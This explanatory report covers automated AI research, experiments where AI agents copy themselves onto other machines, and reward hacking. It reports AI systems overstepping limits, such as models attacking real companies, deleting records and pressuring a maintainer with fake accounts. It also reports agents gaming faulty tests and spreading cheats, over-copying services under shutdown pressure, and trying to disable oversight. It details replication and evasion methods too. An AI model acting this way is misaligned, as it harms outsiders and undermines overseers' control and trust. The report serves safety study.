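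METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, which staff used mainly as an assistant. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

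Individual researchers reported much larger gains. In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought. In a May review, METR (2026) had already objected to such surveys because of their small samples and the difficulty of getting accurate answers.

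Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not mean that the company moved 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code in an hour instead of a day still waits just as long for the training run. Researchers were already disagreeing that spring about how much a company gains from faster staff. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress would take individual gains about ten times as large as those it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replied that people working about 5 times as fast would be enough. If the staff polls are even roughly right, the October figures are closer to Redwood Research's guess than to Anthropic's.

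Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap. METR also pointed to weaknesses in its own analysis. The underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

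METR's result is still the best evidence available, because it came from outside the company and from data on unreleased models. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thinks the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

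### The case that people will remain necessary

The computer scientist Peter Bentley is among those who object that an AI with a good idea for its successor would still need hardware to train that successor, real-world testing to find out whether it works, and human expertise.

The need for hardware may limit how fast AI improves itself more than whether it can. The Decoder reported that in Anthropic's June scenario of full self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace. Better decisions also get more progress from the same chips, which is what Jaffe and Sherburn's ratio measures. For example, a model that can predict how an experiment will turn out may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this on 1,173 past experiments and found that models had closed about half the gap between a crude guess and the best prediction possible given random variation. METR's finding doesn't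 settle how much hardware limits progress, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout. A company with a fixed number of chips might have sped up much less.

The need for real-world testing may limit self-improvement more for some kinds of AI than for others. A program can check a proof or a piece of code in seconds, so a model can practise these tasks on its own. Checking whether a model gives good medical advice takes longer and requires people, including patients. An AI that improved rapidly through practice it could check itself might therefore become very good at mathematics and programming while its other skills lagged behind.

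John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that the recent change is as new as it sounds. In Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), he said that for years people have used one generation of models to write code for the next. He said attempts to have AI train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Critics quoted by Axios likewise saw the milestone as mostly automated coding.

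Physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, replied that the companies are now much closer to those leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing more of the research each month. He said the research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works far faster than people. He said full autonomy is probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

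The companies' plans support Aguirre's view of where AI is heading. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI "researcher" by March 2028. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in March 2026 that full automation might come by the end of the year and no later than 2027, according to Mint.

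Forecast dates have moved closer too. After METR's assessment, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into the AI Futures Model, a published forecasting model, its median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast because it assumes that judgment improves as fast in real research as on their eight problems.

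Bentley's objection describes the systems of 2026 correctly, but it is a weak guide to how long people will stay essential. The need for human expertise is shrinking fastest, at least where computers can check the work. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times about what might become a bottleneck. Aguirre's argument also has a gap. Agents first took over the tasks that were easiest to hand over, so how quickly they reached 26% is poor evidence of how long the last few per cent will take.

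Companies may also choose to keep people involved. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants advanced systems to work within limits and without a high degree of autonomy. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume safety work will keep pace.

### Most of the work and all of the work

AI could greatly speed up research even while people still do a small share of the work. If people do 1% of the work at their usual pace and AI does the rest instantly, the project can go up to 100 times as fast. In May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking how much research could speed up before full automation. If research sped up this much, a company's staff would have far less time to understand each new model before the next one arrived.

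At level 4, a person still asks for the work, corrects it and approves it, and these steps connect each task to the others. A company would stop making new models if the people doing this left, so Anthropic's 26% doesn't mean that Claude could already do a quarter of the work of running Anthropic by itself.

Outsiders also can't easily tell why a person is still involved in a task. The AI may be unable to do it alone, or the company may only want someone to check the results. In the second case, the company could remove the person at any time, and the task would move from level 4 to level 5 without the AI getting any better. A finding that no work is autonomous therefore doesn't show how much AI could do if people let it work alone.

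A company could test whether AI can build new AI systems on its own. It could give agents the same chips, money and time as a team of researchers with AI assistants, let the agents work without any human help, and compare the two resulting models. It could then have the agents' model build its own successor, and so on, to see whether the models kept improving. Shi and colleagues came closest to this experiment, but they covered only one stage of training, and people had first set up a working environment for the agents.

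Even agents that won the comparison would depend on others for electricity, so they would have automated AI research without becoming self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

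## Can AI software install copies of itself on other machines?

AI agents have set up working copies of AI models on other computers in several tests since 2024. The computers had weak defences or none, and no test also required the copies to pay for their own computing power and avoid detection for long.

Amazon's agents spent weeks on one stage of a model's training, but copying a finished model, with all its abilities, means only copying a file of weights. The file's size depends on the number of weights and how precisely it records each one:

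file size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 26 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up 13 gigabytes. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 17 minutes. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each would take about 22 hours.

A copy of a model's weights does nothing until a computer runs it. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) identifies what a model would need to do to spread across the internet. It would have to obtain its weights, start a copy on another computer, find money or computing power to keep the copy running, and keep using that computer without coming back under human control.

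An open-weight model such as Meta's Llama wouldn't have to steal its own weights to copy itself, because anyone can download them. Companies keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers, and those models need much more hardware to run. *The Next Ecology*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that a cluster able to run one costs roughly a million dollars.

Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that text files totaling about 50 kilobytes define an agent built with a framework such as OpenClaw. The agent could copy these files to a new computer almost instantly and keep using a model that a company runs elsewhere. But the company could stop the agent by closing its account, unless the agent had access to someone else's.

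### Tests in which people asked for a copy

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves on a separate file system. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Qwen-2.5-72B in 90%. The researchers announced that AI had crossed a "red line", because several international statements on AI safety had named self-replication as something AI should never do. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* described the result as concerning in some ways but not in others. The task required little more than copying files and starting a program, which coding agents now do routinely.

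RepliBench tested five leading models of the time on the harder parts one at a time, using 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when tested only on the hardest versions. As with ENPIRE's retries, these scores overstate how reliably the models succeed, because one success in ten attempts is enough. A model that succeeds only about 7% of the time on each try could score 50%.

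The models did well at renting computers through providers' websites and handling cryptocurrency. They could not pass an identity check with a made-up document, and they struggled to get past realistic defences around the weights and to set up copies that kept running. *RepliBench* concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving rapidly. A model that fails the test for a necessary part of replication probably can't replicate, but one that passes every test may still be unable to do all the parts in a row.

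In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) gave eight models five small tasks, from copying their own code into a folder to putting it in a neighbouring container, an isolated compartment that holds a program. The models succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts (65%), and three of them passed every task. Each container had about a gigabyte of disk space, so the copies of large models such as GPT-5 could include only the agent's program and not the model itself. No model got above level 2 on the paper's scale of 0 to 5, but none of the tasks went higher. The tasks also left out buying computing power, because it was too complex to simulate.

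Later experiments combined more of the steps. In May 2026 the safety organisation Palisade Research reported that AI models could break into test machines and set up working copies there, as Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* describes. In June another group built a worm around a freely available model and let it spread inside an isolated virtual network, according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

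### Fifteen television boxes

Those experiments don't show whether a model could run on the cheap, poorly protected devices in people's homes. Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied this for Anthropic in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, and they expect small models to be able to do it within months.

One of their experiments tested whether such devices could run a useful model. They bought fifteen unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each and divided a Google model with 26 billion weights among them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of one), so a 500-word answer would take about half an hour. A smaller model, with nine billion weights, got itself running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

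The other experiment tested whether models could spread across a network of eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the experiment completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps, but made mistakes when doing them in sequence.

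Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026) quotes the researchers' summary: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." The simulated devices had no protection at the point of entry, so Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper limit on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 was also far too big for a television box. It worked from a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026). GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură* makes the same point and adds that the experiments demonstrated only parts of the process.

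The forecast depends on cheap devices being able to hold a model that can do the whole job. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the smallest such model is still too big for them, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports. But they calculate that, at the historical rate of improvement, small models will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

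Saxton tested a very small model, with one billion weights, on the cheap single-board computer that helps run his house. A version four times the size would not fit in the board's spare memory. The small model wrote faster than he could read and met six of his eight criteria. He had told it to control only three listed devices, but it also issued a command to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. A model that made mistakes like this while trying to copy itself would often fail, since each step depends on the one before.

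Copies may get better at installing themselves as they spread, even if their weights stay the same. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that the nine-billion-weight model set itself up successfully 45% of the time at first, and 61% to 84% of the time when each generation passed notes to the next. Passing notes is a simple kind of inheritance, which copies would need in order to evolve.

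Copies would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect their number to take days to double, because setting up a model on weak hardware takes 28 to 51 hours for the smaller model and 71 to 150 for the larger. They compared their scenario with Kimwolf, a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) that infected more than two million machines, mostly television boxes, without any AI model copying itself. A botnet that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the larger model. If the number of copies doubled every five days and nobody removed any, one copy would grow to that number in about 85 days. Together, the copies would have at most the computing power of forty H100 chips, about the number in five ordinary AI servers.

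Experts disagreed about how worrying this is. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the work an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a worm that can improvise its way into devices. Both reactions are reasonable, because the experiments don't amount to an emergency, but the missing piece is a better small model, which AI companies are trying to build for commercial reasons.

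### Defences, money and detection

Most of the tests used machines that were easy to break into. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases", and that the results might look much less frightening in a company with even a moderate level of monitoring. His objection is strong for company networks but weaker for homes, where nobody monitors the television for intrusions. Some of the TV boxes that Kimwolf infected had left the factory with the same sort of unprotected entry that Zhou and Freeman left open in their test. Zhou and Freeman also name robot vacuum cleaners as possible future hosts, though worms that attack robots directly are a separate danger.

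Someone has to pay for copies that run on rented computers, and one obstacle to opening an account is the identity checks that the RepliBench models failed. Those models are now more than a year old, and the institute expected better image generators to help later models pass the checks. Hijacked devices are free but weak. A very capable model needs expensive machines, which are few and watched by their owners, while a small model can run in many more places but makes more mistakes. Watkins, a security expert, told Live Science that the hardware requirements make it infeasible at present for anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to replicate itself.

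Moving a large model would also probably look suspicious to whoever monitors a company's network, because it means transferring hundreds of gigabytes. A 13-gigabyte file would be easier to miss. The number of copies will grow only if each copy makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. The larger model in Anthropic's study took at least three days to set up, so defenders who found and cleaned each device within three days would stop it from spreading.

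Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to shut off, but defenders don't always need one. When internet providers quarantined customers whose devices were infected with Mirai, a botnet that appeared in 2016, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. Mirai relied on attacks that its makers had prepared in advance, whereas a model that can work out how to attack unfamiliar devices might return by another route.

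### Would a model copy itself unasked?

In most of these tests, people told the model to replicate. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, instead gave 21 agents ordinary jobs in a simulated company computer system and never mentioned copying. In one job, the agent had to restore a service that was overloaded with requests. In the other, it had to keep a service available while an outside process kept shutting down copies of the service. Each agent did each job ten times, and the researchers counted how often it made more copies than the job required.

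More than half of the agents showed a marked tendency to do so. Results for five of the models show how much this depended on the situation:

| Model behind the agent | Trials with too many copies: busy service | Trials with too many copies: service being shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
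| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The Claude models made exactly as many copies as the busy service needed, but far too many when something was shutting the service down. Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, so testing in only one situation would have given a misleading picture of both. Averages can also be misleading. GPT-4o made 38 copies of the busy service over ten trials, nearly twice as many as the Claude models, but it made too many in only one trial, which probably accounted for about half of the copies.

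Zhang and colleagues also changed the instructions for the busy service to forbid four of the agents from using any of the system's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying. OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two trials instead of nine. Claude Sonnet 4 made as many as before, and Qwen3-32B nearly as many. When Zhang and colleagues added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced, o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two. That difference of one trial in ten is too small to support their conclusion that pressure to survive can override a rule.

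The experiment is good evidence that agents can make too many copies while doing their jobs, which could crash a system or run up a large bill. It is weaker evidence that a model would try to escape, because adding copies is a normal way to keep a busy service running, the agents had permission to manage the system, and all the copies stayed inside it. The commercial models' weights remained on their companies' servers, so those agents were copying a program that calls the model.

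The AI Security Institute suspected that models in 2025 were limited more by ability than by motive, because other researchers had caught leading models trying to disable oversight or copy out their own weights in pursuit of a goal. Motive is also hard to test. Some models in RepliBench noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, and others skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious or reported finishing tasks they had never started. A model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested, or badly because it thinks nothing in the test is real.

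## Would machines that change or copy themselves stop doing what they were built to do?

Some would stop, and a few small ones already have. In experiments, self-improving software has kept changes that only appeared to work, tiny language models have lost abilities that nobody tested for, and AI agents have learned to cheat from one another. Random copying errors are a smaller threat than they sound, because a computer can check that a copy is exact. In the most serious cases of 2026, AI models that had neither changed nor copied themselves broke into real companies' systems while trying to complete exercises people had set them.

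### Changes that pass a flawed test

A self-reprogramming robot keeps whatever its evaluator passes, so the evaluator's mistakes can become part of the robot. Suppose a coding agent proposes 200 changes to a controller, and ten of them are real improvements. The evaluator passes all ten, but it also passes one in twenty of the 190 bad ones. The robot then keeps ten good changes and nine or ten bad ones. If g is the share of proposals that are good, f is the chance that a bad one passes, and good ones always pass, the share of bad changes among those the robot keeps is

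f(1 − g) / (f(1 − g) + g)

The share of approved changes that are bad grows as the robot gets better, because good changes become harder to find. If only one proposed change in a hundred is good and the evaluator's error rates stay the same, 83% of the changes it approves are bad.

More testing will usually expose a change that passed by luck, but not one that exploits a lasting flaw in the evaluator, because that change passes every time. Wang's kitchen robot kept such a skill, which parked it too far from objects to grasp them.

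Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily coding agents do this by giving them programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents were instructed not to write code just to pass particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified.

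Of the agents working alone, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% broke the rule. Cheating was much more common when the instructions also said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left it out. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its tests of AI models' hacking ability.

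Vaid's agents did not permanently change themselves. But RoboEvo² trains its policy on corrections that have passed its own tests. If some of those corrections passed by cheating, the policy would learn to cheat too.

### Changing the test itself

A system that can edit its own evaluator can raise its score without improving at anything. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish between a verifier inside the improver, which decides in every round which changes to keep, and an independent evaluator outside the system's reach. The system may change the verifier because it is part of the improver. Zhou and colleagues argue that the independent evaluator has to judge those changes, because a verifier that judged changes to itself could learn to meet its own standard without getting any better.

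A standard can slip even if nobody edits the verifier. A verifier might accept a new version that is at least 99% as good as the one it replaces, to allow for noise in the measurements. After 100 replacements, the robot could be only 37% as good as the original (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), although every version passed. Comparing each version with the original would have stopped the decline almost at once. Zhou and colleagues deal with a related problem. When people add new tasks to the independent evaluator, old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. They would either retest the earlier versions or keep a fixed set of tasks for every comparison.

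The concern that a system might loosen its own standard is still supported mostly by argument. ENPIRE and Wang's experiment both denied the agents access to the evaluator, so they can't show what agents would do if they had it.

### Copying errors

A machine could also change by accident when it makes a copy. If a design has L elements, and the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, the chance of a perfect copy is

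(1 − u)ᴸ

If each copy has a million elements and copying makes an average of one error per million, 37% of copies are perfect. At an average of ten errors per million, about one copy in 22,000 is perfect.

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how many errors a line of copies can survive. Suppose that the original design reproduces σ times as fast as its faulty versions. Only a fraction (1 − u)ᴸ of its offspring are perfect, so it can hold its place only if

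σ(1 − u)ᴸ > 1, or roughly L < ln σ / u

The error threshold is the maximum length a design can have before copying errors build up faster than selection removes them and the original design disappears. A design that copies itself twice as fast as its faulty versions, with one error per million elements, can have at most about 693,000 elements. Machines past the threshold would stop doing what they were built to do, but most of them would break and soon stop copying themselves.

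Below the threshold, a variant can take over if it is better at copying itself. Suppose that one machine in a thousand copies itself 10% faster than the rest. After t generations, the ratio of the faster kind to the ordinary kind is

1.1ᵗ / 999

The faster kind makes up half the population after about 72 generations, which is six years at one generation a month. After 36 generations it is still only 3%, so people could easily miss it for the first three years. Most new variants also die out by chance. If the number of copies each machine makes varies at random, a single new machine with a 10% advantage has only about an 18% chance of founding a lasting line.

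Copying faster doesn't have to make a machine worse at its job. A robot that used fewer screws might build copies faster and work just as well. But selection would also favour a robot that saved time by skipping the final safety check on each copy.

People can prevent nearly all accidental errors when copying software. A program calculates a checksum, a short number derived from everything in a file, for both the original and the copy. If the two numbers differ, the computer copies the file again. With a common 256-bit checksum, a damaged copy has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching by accident. A 13-gigabyte model contains 104 billion bits. If the copier got one bit in a billion wrong, each unchecked copy would have about a hundred errors, but nearly every copy that passed the check would be perfect.

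Robots that copy their hardware can get much of this protection by building from a stored plan. A worn gear in the parent then doesn't produce a worn gear in the offspring, because the plan still gives the right size. A robot that gets its design by inspecting itself, as Suthakorn and Chirikjian proposed, could pass on its own defects.

### Tiny language models that evolved

An AI model that copies its own file of weights exactly doesn't evolve, because its copies don't vary. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) describes tiny language models, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million weights each, that can make errors when they reproduce. Given a fixed prompt, a model writes out a text that Hintze calls its genome. A surrounding program runs this text as code, which trains a new model to write out the same text. Like the tape in von Neumann's machine, the text is both followed as instructions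 and copied. If the parent writes a wrong character, the offspring inherits the mistake.

The first model's text had 1,791 characters. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies, or roughly one wrong character in 5,400. None of the other 17 could reproduce, because almost any mistake in a program breaks it.

Hintze then made a deliberately poor copier, with exact copies making up only about 5.5% of its offspring. Its settings were stored in lines of text that could change without crashing the program. Each of the 100 models in the population received the same computing budget, B. It spent C on its own training and R on each offspring, so the number of offspring it left was

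k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

The first poor copier left 24. Models that copied themselves more exactly had more working offspring, and after 16 generations 92% of a model's offspring were exact copies. Most of this improvement came from two accidental mutations, which every working model in the last generation had inherited.

Abilities that Hintze did not select for got worse. Hintze followed single lines of descent in which the models carried something besides the code for copying. One line carried a short story that had no use. Over 300 steps, the story shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and drifted from its original meaning. Another line carried 100 facts, and the first model could answer a question about each. After 300 steps, 26 of the facts contained errors and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly.

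A third line carried a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze chose its offspring by their scores in the game, and the controller went from playing no better than chance to a perfect score in 107 steps. But a mutation damaged the system's own check for when training could stop, which doubled the work of making a copy. Hintze was not selecting for efficient copying, so nothing removed the damage.

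These results give good reason to worry about qualities that a robot's evaluator doesn't measure. The makers of a pin-inserting robot may also want it to move quietly and keep away from people's hands. If its copies varied and only their success with pins determined which survived, those habits could decay even if losing them gave the robot no advantage.

In an earlier run, Hintze used a flawed measure of success, choosing parents only by how few resources they used to reproduce. One mutant barely trained its offspring, and they filled 99 of the 100 places in generation 17. None of them could reproduce, so the population died out in the next generation.

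Hintze also tried letting models copy their weights directly, using a program that randomly altered some of the weights. At the highest of four mutation rates, most of the 100 populations died out. In twelve others, a mutation turned off the part of the program that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact and evolution stopped. Hintze concludes that evolution in such models may limit itself, because selection favours accurate copying and a language model, unlike any organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero.

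This makes runaway evolution less likely, but it does not make copies safe, because a model that copies itself exactly passes on every flaw it has. Turning off mutation also helped partly because most mutations broke the copying program. In the block-catching line, where the training code was written to vary only the controller, variation was useful.

Robots that learn would get most of their variation from practice, and exact copying would pass on every learned change, good or bad. Hintze described a software version, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further, but did not test it.

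### Traits that pass through training data

Models can also inherit traits by learning from one another's output. Hintze had a small commercial-grade model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a new model with random initial weights. After two billion tokens of lessons, which took about two days on a powerful chip, the new model could write out the genome almost perfectly. But on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did, and it was more likely to have lost facts its parent was less sure of. Hintze estimates that training 100 better-taught offspring would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card, so evolving capable models this way isn't yet practical.

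Training an existing model on another model's output is much cheaper, and it can pass on traits that nobody intended to teach. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment, published in 2025, in which Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained another model, the student, on the numbers. There was no mention of cats in the lists, but when asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

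The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in a Qwen model, and another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models. This is worrying because someone checking the training data for signs of a harmful trait might find none. Robots that share training recordings could in principle pass on habits in the same way, although these experiments used only language models.

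The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing power by adding a small set of adjustable weights to a model and leaving the original ones alone. If that is right, developers could avoid much of the problem by training models differently. The paper studied only models whose weights anyone can download, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the explanation may not cover the OpenAI results. The cat experiment shows a trait passing from one model to the next, but it does not show whether traits would build up over many generations.

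### Robots that evolve within limits

Engineers can limit how far robots evolve by controlling what can change. In the World Economic Forum article that warned against undue fear, Fumiya Iida described a "mother" robot that his team had built at the University of Cambridge. It made small crawling "children" out of one to five plastic cubes with a motor inside. The team's system tested them automatically, and the mother based the next generation on the best designs. After hundreds of repetitions, the best robots of the last generation completed a movement task twice as quickly as the best of the first.

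Some of the designs surprised the team, but Iida argued that engineers build technology piece by piece and understand why each piece works, so robots like these are "still, and will always be, within our expected boundaries and control".

This reasoning is convincing for the robot in the experiment. The children were too simple to become mothers, and success was measured by a set task, so evolution could produce odd ways of crawling but little else. "Always" goes too far, though, because Iida saw no reason why later robots couldn't reproduce, and his reasoning doesn't cover learned policies, which engineers don't build piece by piece. The limits came from how the team set up the experiment, so they would hold only as long as people kept the evolving robots from changing that setup.

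### AI models that exceeded their instructions

In 2026, AI models went far beyond their instructions without reprogramming or copying themselves. Anthropic examined four such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. The company had been testing its Claude models' hacking skills by having them retrieve a secret from an invented target. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. It also wasn't told which systems it could attack.

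In one of these cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the invented target, downloaded users' data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts after concluding that it was in a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised that the internet was real, but Anthropic thinks this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when the company replayed the situation.

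Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and that biased reasoning had let them dismiss evidence that their targets were real. To test this, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the record and edited the evidence it had. As the signs that the internet was real became clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it hardly changed its actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

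The UK AI Security Institute had a similar case in July. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tests what models can do by giving them internet access and turning off some safety filters. During one test, Mythos 5 submitted harmful code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

In October the institute published its findings on the model's behaviour in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and a longer technical report. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case with simulated tools, so that nothing the model did could reach the real internet. They added up to sixteen pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about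 four additions, the model said more often than not, when they asked it directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But it kept attacking in every trial, even with all sixteen. When they also wrote in the summary that it should not attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real, all concluding that the maintainer was simulated. If the models had just been confused, some of the mistakes should have led them to conclude that the maintainer was real. The pattern therefore supports the researchers' view that the reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, though it isn't evidence of what in the training caused the bias.

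Mythos 5 behaved worst, but other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked even in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the July case separately, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. In separate simulations in September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessors in the replays, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this is partly because it more often recognised that it was being tested.

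In these incidents, the models tried to finish the task they had been given and disregarded limits that people took for granted. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned exercise, cooperated with other copies or tried to hide what they had done. Both organisations studied models that people had told to break into computers, with safeguards off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* says it is unclear whether the same faulty reasoning would appear in other situations.

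Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in the models' training. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the training was not directly rewarding it. Newer models also showed less of it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Departures from intended behaviour can therefore become rarer as people update a model, if they look for them.

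Exact copying makes a flaw like this matter more, because every copy has it. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. If each copy does ten tasks a day, one copy would do something harmful about once every three years, while a thousand copies together would do so about once a day.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A group of agents can also change its behaviour while every agent's weights stay the same. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they copied one another's cheating. Agents in a team shared a file that listed their teammates' code and whether the system had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

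Catching the cheat helped only partly. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid gives two explanations, and both are probably right. One is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, and they often mentioned the label as their reason for copying. The other is that the cheat shows them a method that works, which would explain why many copied it even after the reviewer had rejected it.

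Vaid tested how far cheating could spread in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid controlled one agent, which cheated in every round. The share of cheaters among the others rose from 11% in the round after the planted agent first cheated to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The planted agent probably didn't cause all of the cheating, because in another experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail the faulty test. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

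The cheating spread more easily than it lasted. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. So the cheating depended mostly on what the agents could see at the time, and erasing the shared record would probably stop much of it. But if a system trained on the accepted work, the habit of cheating could become part of its weights, which Vaid describes as an open problem.

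The results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments don't show how often cheating starts in working teams. But robots that share code, as ENPIRE's eight benches did, use the same kind of channel. If one bench's agent found a way to fool its evaluator, the other seven could copy the trick as easily as a real improvement.

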